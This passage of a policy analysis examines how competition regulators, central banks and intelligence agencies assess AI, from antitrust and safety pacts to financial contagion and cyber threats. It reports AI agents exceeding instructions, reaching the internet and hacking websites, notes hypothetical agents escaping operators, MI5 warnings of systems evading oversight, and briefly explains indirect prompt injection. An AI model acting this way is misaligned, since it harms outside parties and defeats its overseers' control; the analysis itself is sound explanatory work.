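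Finally, a company can offer its partner's model to its existing customers. Microsoft, for example, added AI to its Microsoft 365 office software under the name Copilot. An independent developer with an equally good assistant has to persuade the same businesses to take on another supplier.

FTC staff said they had not assessed whether anyone broke the law, and they presented the effects on rivals as matters to watch. The partnership also helped competition, since Microsoft's money helped OpenAI, then a small laboratory, challenge Google. The exclusivity did not last, and OpenAI has since signed large computing contracts with Oracle and Amazon. This suggests that a successful developer can escape this kind of dependence, though a weaker one might not.

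According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a firm that controls one market may have an incentive to shut rivals out of a related one if it could make more by monopolising the related market than by licensing its model. Suppose a developer earns US$50 million a year by licensing its model to a legal software company, but would earn US$80 million from its own legal software if that company lost access. The developer would make more by cutting the company off. But if the company could switch to another model of similar quality, the developer would lose the US$50 million and gain little. Much of the dispute about AI and competition is therefore about how easily customers can find a substitute model.

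### What the regulators did about it

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was among the first to act. In May 2023 it began a review of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and published an initial report that September, according to SCL's *CMA issues report on foundation models* (2024). In April 2024 its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in a CMA press release, "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns."

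Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* lists Cardell's three concerns. Firms that control critical inputs might withhold them from rivals, powerful incumbents might use their customers to distort choice, and partnerships among the leading players might strengthen their existing positions. In its *Update Paper*, the CMA called it essential to keep fully independent developers competing with one another.

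The CMA planned to use new powers over digital markets and to examine partnerships more closely, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI foundation models*. The results were modest, and the CMA found it easier to act where AI involved an established monopoly than where two companies were building something new. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. That October it placed Google's search business, including its AI-generated answers, under the new digital regime, but left out Google's Gemini assistant.

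In July 2024 the heads of the American, British and European authorities set out shared concerns in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024), written in the interests of "fair, open, and competitive markets". Their main concerns closely matched Cardell's, and they also warned that algorithms might help competitors to fix prices (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models*). The law firm Mintz (2024) observed that they mentioned no specific enforcement action. Two of the four signatories, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the US Justice Department, left office around the change of administration six months later.

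The FTC released its partnership study in the last days of the Biden administration. Ferguson (2025), who then became the FTC's chairman, dissented in part. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* stressed AI's potential benefits for innovation, growth and productivity, much as the Council of Economic Advisers would a year later. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) still called the study's significance uncertain.

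American enforcers have since focused on particular companies. Bologa describes a reported FTC investigation of Arm, which licenses essential processor designs and has begun to sell data-centre chips in competition with its customers. The Justice Department is also inquiring into Nvidia's US$12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website where developers download open models.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has mostly monitored developments in AI. Its *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025) covers investment and partnerships, but also fake reviews, manipulative design, misleading claims and scams. When it announced the paper, the ACCC repeated its support for a monitoring function under the government's proposed digital competition regime.

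Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy* that even this much attention is premature, because regulators began investigating a young market with thousands of new startups before anyone could identify significant harm to competition. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) partly supports this view, finding that models stay at the economic frontier (the best quality available at a given price) for only a few months and that buyers have been getting better models for much less money.

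That is strong evidence about models but weak evidence about the markets that supply them. A dozen developers could compete fiercely while all buying chips from Nvidia and renting computers from the same three cloud companies. The OECD also found that market shares were hard to measure and that nearly all the leading models came from the United States or China.

### Safety as a selling point and as an excuse

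None of the main risks in these documents is catastrophic. When the CMA launched its review, it left safety and security to other parts of government. The joint statement and the FTC study concern the power firms have over rivals and customers. Scams are perhaps the most harmful of the ACCC's topics, but they are not a catastrophic risk.

In 2026 the FTC used its consumer protection powers to investigate AI companies. The companies had disclosed that some of their agents exceeded their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 30 September a senior official described an industry-wide investigation of dangers to consumers. Two weeks later, CBS News' *FTC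 issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

*The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports Ferguson's view that human operators are responsible for "rogue" AI. This is roughly what Graham Allison's theory would predict, because the FTC treated a question about control of AI as one about companies' duties to consumers. The approach could still improve safety, since a firm that expects to pay for its agents' behaviour will watch them more closely. It would not help much with a disaster larger than any firm could pay for.

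Competition officials argue that competition makes AI safer. If buyers can choose among several developers, one with unreliable models loses business, whereas a monopolist can neglect quality and keep its customers. The EU's top antitrust enforcer made broadly this argument in September 2026, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The argument is convincing for faults that customers notice and suffer from, such as false answers. It is much weaker for a model that helps a stranger attack a power station, because the buyer doesn't bear the damage and may never learn of the danger.

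An article in Lawfare argues that competition may reward developers who skip safety work when that work takes time and buyers cannot see it, and that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages rivals from cooperating on safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. He warned that in as little as six months AI agents might be able to shut down the internet, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

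Ferguson answered within days, saying he was giving his personal opinion. He said companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Rules that a large developer can afford may ruin a small one, and an agreement to slow down would protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Hanley and Rao, who come from the anti-monopoly movement, also called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), but they proposed a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

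This suspicion about the companies' motives is reasonable, but the danger may still be real. A slowdown could enrich Anthropic and also prevent a disaster. Regulators who believe this could ask for terms that an incumbent would dislike, such as government supervision, a fixed end date and access for newcomers.

American law makes private cooperation of this kind risky. Courts condemn some agreements among rivals, such as price-fixing, without hearing any justification, and judge others under a "rule of reason" by their overall effect on competition. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding for contracts would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous, and said such claims should be made to Congress. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent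 a coordinated pause even if the developers verified one another's compliance.

Within weeks of Amodei's appeal, a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Lawfare proposed that Congress protect safety cooperation by law, as it already protects the sharing of information about cyberattacks, or that enforcers promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

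The administration has so far been unsympathetic to the companies' request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Technology leaders did sign a self-regulatory accord at the White House on 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Khan dismissed the accord, calling self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", and urged Congress to act (ABC News, 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether cooperation on safety needed special protection or fitted within existing law.

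### A few trusted firms or open models

Security officials and competition regulators disagree most directly about who should be allowed to use a dangerous model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. The main argument for doing this is that defenders who get the model first can find and repair weaknesses before criminals have a comparable tool. A developer can also supervise 40 users much more easily than 40 million.

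ProMarket, which publishes commentary on competition policy, took the opposite view of this programme, Project Glasswing. It objected that forty of the world's most powerful firms were sharing technical data in private while their rivals had no access to the model. Google, for example, could secure its systems before smaller competitors could, and use that advantage to win customers. A court might treat the arrangement as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal whatever its purpose.

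Both arguments depend heavily on how long the restriction lasts. Much of the security benefit comes early, while members repair the flaws they find, but the damage to competition grows as customers move to those members. A short restriction, with published criteria for joining, would keep most of the protection with less harm to competition. But if each new model is more dangerous than the last, successive short restrictions could amount to a permanent one.

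The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, so anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's permission. This lets a small company build a product without depending on a rival's cloud or prices. It also means the developer cannot withdraw the model after discovering a dangerous ability, or stop a user from removing its safeguards. FTC staff noted that a model's openness can affect both competition and consumer protection.

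In July 2026 the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, amid talk that Chinese ones threatened national security. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea, according to Masnick (2026), a critic of such limits. OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed they had not, and Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not sign. Commercial interest could explain much of this, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to its own. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government was also deciding that month which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

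The government therefore gave more weight to security when it controlled access to models itself and more to competition when companies asked to coordinate. Justice Department officials had resisted the companies' security argument before. PYMNTS reported that technology companies were trying to fend off antitrust enforcement by describing themselves as quasi-national champions in the AI race, and that the assistant attorney general was unpersuaded. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the acting head of the antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said his staff discussed "every single day" how to keep America strong in AI without permitting unlawful collaboration.

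Open models do not guarantee dispersed power either. About six weeks after organising the letter, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about 86 times its annual revenue of US$150 million. Nvidia has pledged to keep the site open to other companies' models and chips. In a letter that Bologa quotes, ten civil society organisations replied that Europe might replace dependence on a few closed models with dependence on one chipmaker.

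European regulators are examining the pledge, but Hugging Face is so small that the takeover would not normally need their approval. Approval is usually required only when at least two of the firms involved each have EU-wide turnover above €250 million. Nvidia has already challenged the EU's review of its earlier purchase of the Israeli company Run:ai, which also fell below that threshold, and an EU court is due to rule in December 2026.

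## Finance ministries and central banks: AI as a threat to the financial system

Competition officials feared that circular deals such as Microsoft's with OpenAI might shut out rivals. Central bankers worry instead that if one company in the circle fails, the others will lose money at the same time. Central bankers are economists too, but they have spent decades preparing for rare, sudden and very expensive events, so some economic agencies do take unlikely disasters into account.

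### Preparing for a disaster without knowing its odds

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads through a whole system, such as banking. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, other banks could not tell which of their trading partners would fail next. They stopped lending to one another, and companies that had never dealt with Lehman could not borrow. No single bank has much reason to prevent this, because most of the damage falls on others.

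Governments therefore gave the job to public bodies. In Britain it belongs to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC). According to the Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the FPC's main task is to identify systemic risks and remove or reduce them. It also supports the government's economic policy, but the main task takes priority. The Productivity Commission has no comparable duty.

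One of the main tools is the stress test, in which officials invent a severe scenario and calculate whether banks would survive it. In 2025 the Bank of England had the largest British lenders calculate their losses if house prices fell by 28% and unemployment rose to 8.5%. The test didn't require anyone to estimate how likely this was. International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists run a similar test on banks worldwide. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) reported in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would be left with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier.

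Capital is money from shareholders, which a bank does not have to repay. In November 2026 the FPC kept its capital benchmark for major banks at 13% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). A bank that meets the benchmark and has £100 billion of assets on this measure could lose £13 billion before its creditors lost anything. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so it offers some protection against disasters that nobody foresaw.

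Regulators also plan for service failures. British rules require firms to assume that disruption will happen and to decide how long each important service, such as card payments, can be down before the harm becomes intolerable. Firms must then show they could restore the service within that time.

This way of planning still involves probability. Someone has to decide how severe a scenario should be, and officials who call a scenario "severe but plausible" have roughly judged its likelihood. Bank of England economists have also used cost-benefit analysis to help set the overall level of capital, comparing the damage from past banking crises with the cost of more expensive loans. They had many banking crises to study, but AI has never caused a financial crisis, so the authorities have to rely more heavily on scenarios when planning for AI.

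Scenarios can also be too mild. In September 2022 the price of British government bonds fell faster than many pension funds' safety margins allowed for, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to stop a spiral of forced selling.

### How AI could cause a financial crisis

Older trading programs follow programmers' fixed rules, while newer ones learn from experience and can read text such as news reports. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve who chairs its committee on financial stability, discussed the newer programs in a May 2026 speech, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026). She warned that they might all trade in the same direction, manipulate prices, or learn to collude without anyone telling them to.

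Suppose forty investment funds use trading systems built on the same AI model, and a misleading headline suggests that a large bank is short of cash. The systems might all reach the same conclusion, sell within the same second, and then treat the falling price as further evidence that the headline was right. Human traders would react in different ways, and some would call a contact first.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC gave a similar warning in November. The FPC was concerned about AI agents at different institutions reacting to similar information, in payments as well as trading. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw US$42 billion in a single day using ordinary phones and computers. If savers had AI agents moving their money, they could empty a bank even faster.

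Some evidence suggests that AI could reduce some financial risks. Cook described an experiment by two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, who put AI agents into a simplified investment game. The agents relied more on data and followed the crowd less than people do, which might lead to fewer asset price bubbles. But copies of one model could each ignore the crowd and still make the same mistake, because they all reason in the same way. The experiment is therefore more reassuring about bubbles than about sudden, simultaneous selling.

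Firms can also fail together because they depend on the same supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. Cook pointed out that AI may make such accidents more likely, since programmers who use it can produce code faster than reviewers can check it. Competition regulators dislike concentrated supply because it can raise prices, while financial authorities care more about whether a bank could switch to another supplier on the day its usual one fails. Having several suppliers helps little if they all run the same faulty software.

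The companies building AI could cause a financial crisis by running out of money. Vamvakidis and Wu reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023. Investors and lenders had provided about US$300 billion in equity and US$650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of US$1.4 trillion in future revenue. If an AI developer cannot buy the chips or computing it promised to buy, the supplier loses the sales and its shares in the developer fall in value. The revenue that lenders were counting on then does not arrive.

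The main danger to the financial system is the debt used to fund AI investment. The dotcom crash of 2000 wiped out trillions of dollars in share value but caused only a mild American recession, partly because shareholders bore most of the losses. In 2008, much of the loss fell on banks that had borrowed heavily. The Bank of England estimates that large technology companies will issue more than US$305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. In the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its Financial Policy Committee described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

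The US Treasury also drafted a report on the extensive economic damage that would follow if AI repeated the dotcom bubble, according to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026). Cook was less worried about total debt, because she thought even very ambitious borrowing plans would probably not return the economy to the debt levels that preceded the 2008 crisis. The boom also has benefits while it lasts. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said in November that AI investment was helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

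A slump in AI would hurt lenders to the companies building it, but lenders could also lose money if AI progresses rapidly and replaces the companies they have lent to. After a large AI company launched products for the software industry, investors demanded higher interest from riskier technology companies, and many withdrew money from funds that lend to such businesses. Cook gave this as an example of AI disrupting a whole sector.

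### Cyberattack, the most immediate concern

In May 2026 HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms behave, issued a joint statement on frontier models. They said the models' hacking abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at higher speed and lower cost (Insurance Journal, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They wanted firms to get better at detecting, containing and recovering from attacks.

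Bailey explained the technical reason in July in the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee. He wrote, citing tests by the AI Security Institute, that the newest models could complete longer and more complex software tasks. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a bank's software takes many steps, some of which fail. A model that can write code, use tools and recover from errors is therefore much more useful to an attacker than one that can only answer questions.

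Banks have suffered cyberattacks for decades. UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, said in its summary of the July stability report that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of this risk. Attacks had already become much faster. In more than 70% of cases reported in 2026, according to Vamvakidis and Wu, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it, more than double the share in 2021.

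Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could cross borders. At the end of August he warned about frontier models in the *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). He called cyber risk from these models the "most immediate concern" for the financial system, as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. He wanted firms to prepare for attacks that hit several of them at once, and to be able to rebuild their systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines.

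Martin compared this with a worst case in Britain's 2026 National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on hard drives in the financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years. Meanwhile, people would stop trusting their account balances and try to withdraw their money, which could cause even banks that were not attacked to fail.

Capital would be of little help in such an attack, because a bank without a reliable record of what it owes to whom cannot pay anyone safely. This may be why the Bank of England's plans for frontier AI concentrate on keeping services running. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank will include AI threats in its 2027 operational resilience stress test and is preparing an exercise in which financial authorities coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once.

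Banks can also use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own software, and Cook thought AI might leave financial institutions more resilient. But banks have to repair old systems without interrupting payments, and an attacker needs only one flaw that they have missed.

### How the US Treasury came to see frontier models as urgent

In the United States, much of the alarm concerned Fedwire, a payment system run by the Federal Reserve. Banks, other institutions with Federal Reserve accounts and the Treasury use it to send one another money instantly. In the first quarter of 2026 it carried more than 54 million transfers, worth over US$283 trillion in total, or about US$4.6 trillion each working day. At that rate, Fedwire takes about seven working days to move as much money as the American economy produces in a year.

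If Fedwire stopped, a bank expecting US$5 billion in the morning might be unable to make its own payments in the afternoon, and the banks waiting for those payments would have the same problem. A few private systems could carry some but not all of the traffic. Banks, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had been working for years on other ways to move money during an outage.

In early 2026, financial institutions warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that advanced AI models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including US payment systems. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that the warnings led him to become more involved in AI policy. The pressure increased in the spring with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

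In April Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the chief executives of the most important banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. Days later, Bessent praised the model at a public event as a leap that would keep the United States ahead of China, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. He put the American lead at three to six months. Over the next two months he helped move the administration away from its hands-off approach and shape an executive order on frontier models.

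Mueller's account of the banks' influence relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks, and the Treasury did not comment on it. The banks may also have had mixed motives. They had warned that letting more non-banks use the Federal Reserve's payment systems would add to the danger, and some of those non-banks compete with them. But the banks had raised concerns about payments long before Mythos, and British officials reached a similar judgement about frontier models within weeks of the April meeting.

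Graham Allison's theory that officials' posts shape their opinions explains this episode fairly well. Bessent found frontier models dangerous as an economic official, approaching them through the banks and payment systems for which his department is responsible. In June he said he thought about AI every day because of "the financial system and our responsibility of guiding the American economy". The banks' argument, as Mueller reported it, was that Fedwire had no full substitute. It did not depend on any estimate of the chance that a model would disable Fedwire.

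### The same authorities promote AI

Bessent also described his job as finding the right balance between innovation and safety while keeping the lead over China. He chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the committee of American regulators that Congress created after 2008 to watch for systemic risk. In December 2025 he announced that the Council would give more weight to economic growth. He also planned a working group that would look for ways to use AI to make finance more resilient, and would monitor the risks of AI.

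By September 2026 AI had become a political problem for Bessent. Williams (2026) reported in *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* that members of both parties raised their anxieties about AI when he testified to a House committee. Two weeks later the Council met in private. The Treasury's public summary, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), described the financial system as resilient and reported on regulators' work to simplify their rules. It mentioned technological innovation but no specific danger from AI. This contrasts sharply with the urgency of April, though a short summary is poor evidence of what the members discussed.

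HM Treasury has similarly mixed aims. In January 2026 it appointed two AI champions, executives from Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group, to help financial firms adopt AI faster. The same month, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to the risks, and called for AI-specific stress tests. The joint warning about frontier models came four months later.

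The Financial Stability Board has also encouraged AI adoption. In June it consulted on 12 sound practices meant to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). It released the practices in October, less than two months after Bailey's warning to the G20.

These aims are partly compatible. A bank that refuses to use AI will find its own flaws more slowly than its attackers do, and Bailey said that the Board was studying how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defence. But as more banks adopt the same few models, the danger grows that they will all fail together. Regulators could require banks to keep a second supplier, or staff who can do the work by hand. That would cost money every year and cancel some of the savings the champions are supposed to promote.

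### Harms that do not pass through a balance sheet

Financial authorities are good at noticing dangers that would reduce the value of what institutions own or stop them from paying what they owe. If a terrorist used AI to create a dangerous virus, a central bank's models could estimate the fall in share prices, the insurance claims and the loan defaults. The models would include the deaths only through their effect on output and debts.

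If someone used AI to make a pathogen and caused a pandemic, central banks could do a lot to steady markets afterward. When investors rushed to sell assets in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England created money to buy government bonds on a huge scale, and markets recovered. But central banks cannot develop a vaccine, and they have no power to prevent AI models from producing instructions for making a pathogen.

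Loss of control receives a little more attention. In its November report the FPC wrote that recent incidents had illustrated "the challenges in aligning and controlling" AI agents, both individually and in groups, but it treated the problem as a source of cyber and operational risk. An agent that escaped its operators and broke into a clearing bank would clearly fall within the FPC's remit, but the committee would have no particular reason to look for one that hid on rented computers for a year without affecting markets.

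Stress tests are also built on the assumption that someone will recover. To rebuild a payment system from scratch, a bank needs engineers, electricity and customers who still have a use for money. A disaster that left a country without these would be far worse than any scenario in a stress test, and a larger capital buffer would not help the country survive it.

Bailey went beyond finance in one respect. He told the G20 that many countries lacked safeguards on how companies develop and release advanced models, and he wanted governments to make closing those gaps a global priority. Such safeguards could protect hospitals and laboratories as well as banks, but only if testers look for more than the danger to payments, because a model that passes every test of its hacking ability could still help someone make a biological weapon.

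## Intelligence and cyber agencies: hostile use of AI and systems that escape control

Intelligence analysts usually start with who might cause harm, whereas the Bank of England can prepare for a payment failure without knowing this. Analysts ask whether a person, group or state could do serious harm and whether it wants to. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer expressed this as a formula in which perceived threat equals an adversary's estimated capability multiplied by its estimated intent. If either is zero, so is the perceived threat. France has enough nuclear weapons to destroy London, but British analysts do not worry about them because France has no wish to use them that way.

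The formula of capability and intent suits hackers, spies and terrorists, but not an AI system that escapes its operators, which could be very capable without having anything an analyst would recognise as intent. Most of what intelligence agencies publish about AI concerns people who misuse it, but the head of MI5 has said his service must also consider systems that nobody directs.

### How analysts make a threat assessment

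Britain publishes the rules its intelligence analysts follow, which are set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the post was created in 2005 and its holder now leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts. Analysts collect secret and public information, compare rival explanations, and record evidence that contradicts their conclusion. In its Common Analytical Standards, PHIA (2025) asks them to give each judgement a timeframe and a probability, so that it can be checked against events.

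Analysts express the probability in words, each of which has an approximate range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

According to PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts avoid figures such as 55% because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a number would look too precise. But readers often misunderstand the words analysts use instead. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that quiz takers disagreed more about "realistic possibility" than about any other phrase. Allies also use different scales. NATO's "likely" runs from 60% to 90%, so it includes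 everything British analysts call "highly likely".

The scale is least informative about catastrophes. A one-in-20 chance and a one-in-a-million chance both count as a "remote chance", although the first is 50,000 times greater. That difference hardly matters for a burglary, but it might decide whether it is worth paying to prevent an event that could kill millions of people.

Analysts rate their confidence separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low. An analyst might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a candidate winning a foreign election with no reliable polls, but with high confidence in the first estimate and low confidence in the second. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. AI is complex and changeable, which will tend to lower confidence in judgements about it.

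The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, used this method to judge it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated, advanced cyberattacks by 2027. Hackers were already using AI to research their victims and write simple malware, so their intent was hardly in doubt and the judgement depended on their capability. They could automate parts of an attack, such as finding a weakness or altering their software to avoid detection, but the NCSC expected that a skilled person would still have to take part.

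The analysts judged a major change in how attacks work to be "unlikely", which on PHIA's scale means a 25% to 35% chance. A hospital manager who read the word as "no need to prepare" would be making a serious mistake.

It is hard to tell whether the forecast was good. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do 80% to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations. People still chose the targets and made the main decisions, so the attack was not fully automated. Even a fully automated attack would not have refuted the forecast, since events with a 30% chance still happen fairly often. Only a long record of forecasts can show whether events an agency calls unlikely happen about as often as it predicts.

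The NCSC's analysts also judged that, if defences lagged or did not change, there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. This judgement is conditional, so the overall chance could be lower. Suppose the chance of such a lag was 70%, and that critical systems would become no more vulnerable without one. If "realistic possibility" means 45%, the overall chance would be 70% of 45%, or about 32%, which counts as "unlikely".

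The public version of the forecast gives no confidence ratings. Its analysts acknowledged that AI would help defenders and had great potential for efficiency, but they did not estimate the value of either benefit. The Productivity Commission, by contrast, put a figure on AI's benefits but not on its harms.

### The risks the agencies rank first

The agencies give cyberattacks the most attention. When a software maker releases a security fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the update. By 2025 this took them only days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten the time further. It also expected skilled groups to use AI to find unreported flaws, for which no fix exists.

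The NCSC expected the greatest benefits to go to a few states with money, expertise and good data. Criminals would mostly adapt commercial or open models, and some would sell the resulting tools to less skilled customers. Attackers can also exploit AI systems themselves. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a company's AI assistant reads them and carries them out.

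Defenders can use AI too, but the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to it for cyber defence by 2027, so it thought a divide between well-protected and vulnerable organisations was almost certain. In January 2024 the NCSC had forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

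American agencies say more about who the attackers are. The U.S. Intelligence Community described China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. Money is also a strong motive. North Korean hackers probably stole US$2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which helps pay for the country's weapons. In her March 2026 statement to senators, Gabbard (2026) also described an August 2025 extortion campaign in which hackers used an AI tool against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One called this a Chinese operation, but her prepared statement does not name a country.

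Espionage matters to these agencies partly because a frontier model's weights are a computer file. Training the model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a thief who copies the file gets the same abilities and can remove the safeguards. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, the director general's annual speech in October (McCallum, 2025), describes a steady stream of attempts to lure British academic experts as part of secret technology transfer to China. The American assessment discusses China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its section on AI does not mention model theft.

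American intelligence agencies' public warnings about foreign influence have varied with the administration. In 2024 intelligence officials told senators that generative AI would make election interference easier for groups with few resources, and that Russia was using AI tools in its influence campaigns in Ukraine. The Trump administration then dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation, and by 2026 the agencies barely mentioned the subject, although Defense One reported that AI-made disinformation had spread. Officials abroad continued to warn about it. McCallum said hostile states were using AI to manipulate elections, and in February 2025 Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic security service, warned that fake content made with AI would erode trust in institutions.

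McCallum also said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and studying possible targets. He did not say whether any had succeeded. An AI system that explains how to build a simple bomb may save an attacker some time, but similar instructions have been online for decades. Help with a biological weapon would be much more serious, because few people have the skills to make one.

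The American agencies, however, published almost nothing about AI and biological weapons. Their assessment warned that advances in gene editing, synthetic biology and bioinformatics could lead to new biological threats or accidental releases, but the section on weapons of mass destruction does not mention AI and concentrates on states. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged that China, North Korea and Russia probably can produce traditional biological agents, and that most states with chemical or biological programmes want the weapons for limited uses such as assassination. The agencies may have said more about AI in secret, but in public they have left most of the discussion of AI and pandemics to scientists and the institutes that test models.

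### MI5 and AI systems that nobody directs

McCallum spent most of his speech on human adversaries. He said MI5 was running a near-record number of terrorism investigations, was investigating 35% more people for involvement in state threats than a year earlier, and had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal plots backed by Iran. He raised AI near the end, as a final risk he could not ignore.

McCallum began with how terrorists and hostile states use AI, then turned to its benefits. MI5 officers already use AI to search large collections of images for a gun, and thousands of messages for a phrase that might reveal an assassination plot. He then said that MI5 also needed to look ahead to the dangers of AI systems that act on their own and "may evade human oversight and control".

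McCallum acknowledged the danger of hype, called himself broadly a technological optimist, and said he was not forecasting the plot of a Hollywood film. But he argued that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" and could cause it anyway, so it would be reckless to ignore the possibility. In Singer's terms, he dropped intent from the formula and treated AI more as a safety engineer treats a dam.

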